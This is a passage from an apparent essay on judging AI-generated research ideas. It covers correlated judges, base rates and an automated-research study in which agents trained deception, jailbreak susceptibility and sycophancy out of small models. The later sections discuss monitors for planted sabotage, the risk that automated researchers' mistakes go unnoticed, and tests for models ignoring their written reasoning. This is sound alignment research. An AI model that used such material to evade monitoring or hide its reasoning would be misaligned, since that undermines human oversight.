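$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50 percent and about 0.29 bits when it is 95 percent. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that people might see a confidently predicted result as only an incremental advance. They add that a model's prediction may reflect a gap or an error in the literature, in which case testing it could lead to a breakthrough.

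The size of the benefit matters as well. Suppose two experiments would each take two weeks. One has an 80 percent chance of saving the researcher's group a week of later work, and the other has a 10 percent chance of saving 40 weeks. The expected savings are 0.8 weeks and 4 weeks, so only the experiment less likely to succeed is expected to save more time than it takes. A base model's probabilities don't include an estimate of how much time an idea would save, so people who know the project have to supply one.

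### When good ideas are rare

A judge who seems accurate can still pass mostly bad ideas when bad ideas far outnumber good ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled ideas are good, and a judge passes 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 16 good ideas and 98 bad ones pass, so only 14 percent of the ideas that pass are good.

A second judge with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the first judge's, would pass about 13 of the good ideas and 10 of the bad ones. More than half of the 23 remaining ideas would then be good, but the two judges together would have rejected about seven good ones.

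The improvement depends on independence. If both judges like confident prose, a bad idea in confident prose will pass twice. Let $q$ be the share of good ideas (or of bad ones) that each judge passes, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their verdicts within that group. The share that both judges pass is

$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q).$$

| Correlation between verdicts | Good ideas left | All ideas left | Share that are good |
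|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 23 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 45 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 68 | 21% |
| 1 | 16 | 114 | 14% |

A second judge adds nothing if its correlation with the first is 1. Running the same model with two different prompts may come close to this. Models from different companies can share biases too. On BrainBench, the correlation in which cases judges found hard averaged 0.75 between two models and 0.15 between a model and the human experts. So a model and a person make a better pair than two models, provided both have some skill. Luo and colleagues report that combining human and machine judgements on BrainBench beat either alone. The experiment in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used the 100 test cases GPT-4 had written, because the models' lead over people was smaller on those.

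The researcher who guided the branching isn't an independent judge either. They chose each of the idea's ancestors and will probably like the result for the same reasons. A colleague who hasn't seen the tree is a better second judge.

The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. A judge with those pass rates would choose the good idea from a pair of one good and one bad 85 percent of the time, if it guessed whenever both or neither passed. On TASTE's clear cases, people chose correctly 77 percent of the time and the best model 60 percent. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time might pass 30 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones. That would reduce the 1,000 samples to 104, including 6 of the 20 good ideas. A second independent judge with the same pass rates would leave about 12, including about 2 of the original 20.

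With judges that weak, it's better to use their scores to decide which ideas to read first than to reject any. Raising the share of good ideas before judging would help too, but it's hard. In TASTE, even after filtering kept only three of every 80 proposals, just 14 percent of researchers' scores were a 4 or 5.

### Letting an experiment decide

If a test takes little enough time and compute, nobody has to predict its result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents at Anthropic that worked this way in 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a tuned model, and tried to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here meant abandoning a true answer to agree with the user.

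For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any outcome. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics card. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. With $s_b$ for the new score on benchmark $b$, $s_b^0$ for the original score, and 1 as the maximum, the method's score was

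$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{k}\frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}\right)^{1/k}.$$

Each fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Because the formula multiplies them, a method that achieves 60 percent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero. The program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from the agents, and the top method for each of the ten faults beat the original model on it. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not generalise.

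For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results.

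Agents also did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction, and exploring a wider range of methods wasn't associated with higher scores. So for problems like these, where testing is quick, a base model's variety may be less useful than another hundred trials. But agents that had to meet a novelty requirement sometimes found better methods.

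This approach works for questions where researchers can measure success quickly and check it with a second test that the method wasn't designed to pass. It could suit a search for a training recipe that reduces sycophancy or a monitor that catches more planted sabotage. A small model also has to be a reasonable stand-in for the larger one people care about. Chen and colleagues checked this by repeating the best methods on models up to 4.7 times as large.

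Testing ideas against a benchmark doesn't work where people can't yet tell a good answer from a bad one. Chen and colleagues give two examples from alignment: supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check, and eliciting a model's knowledge. They cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems because the people judging the work would miss mistakes. There is also no benchmark for arguments about what future systems will do, or for whether an existing benchmark measures the right thing.

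Many ideas from document frames are partly testable. Running the twin-problem test on 50 arithmetic problems would take an afternoon and show how often a model follows the twin's reasoning. It wouldn't show whether the test detects unused reasoning, because nobody knows when an ordinary model is ignoring its reasoning. A researcher could partly check this by training one small model to ignore its written reasoning and another to take its answer from the reasoning's last line. The idea isn't worth more work if the test doesn't distinguish these two models. Even if it does, the researcher still has to judge whether ordinary models ignore their reasoning in a similar enough way for the test to detect it.
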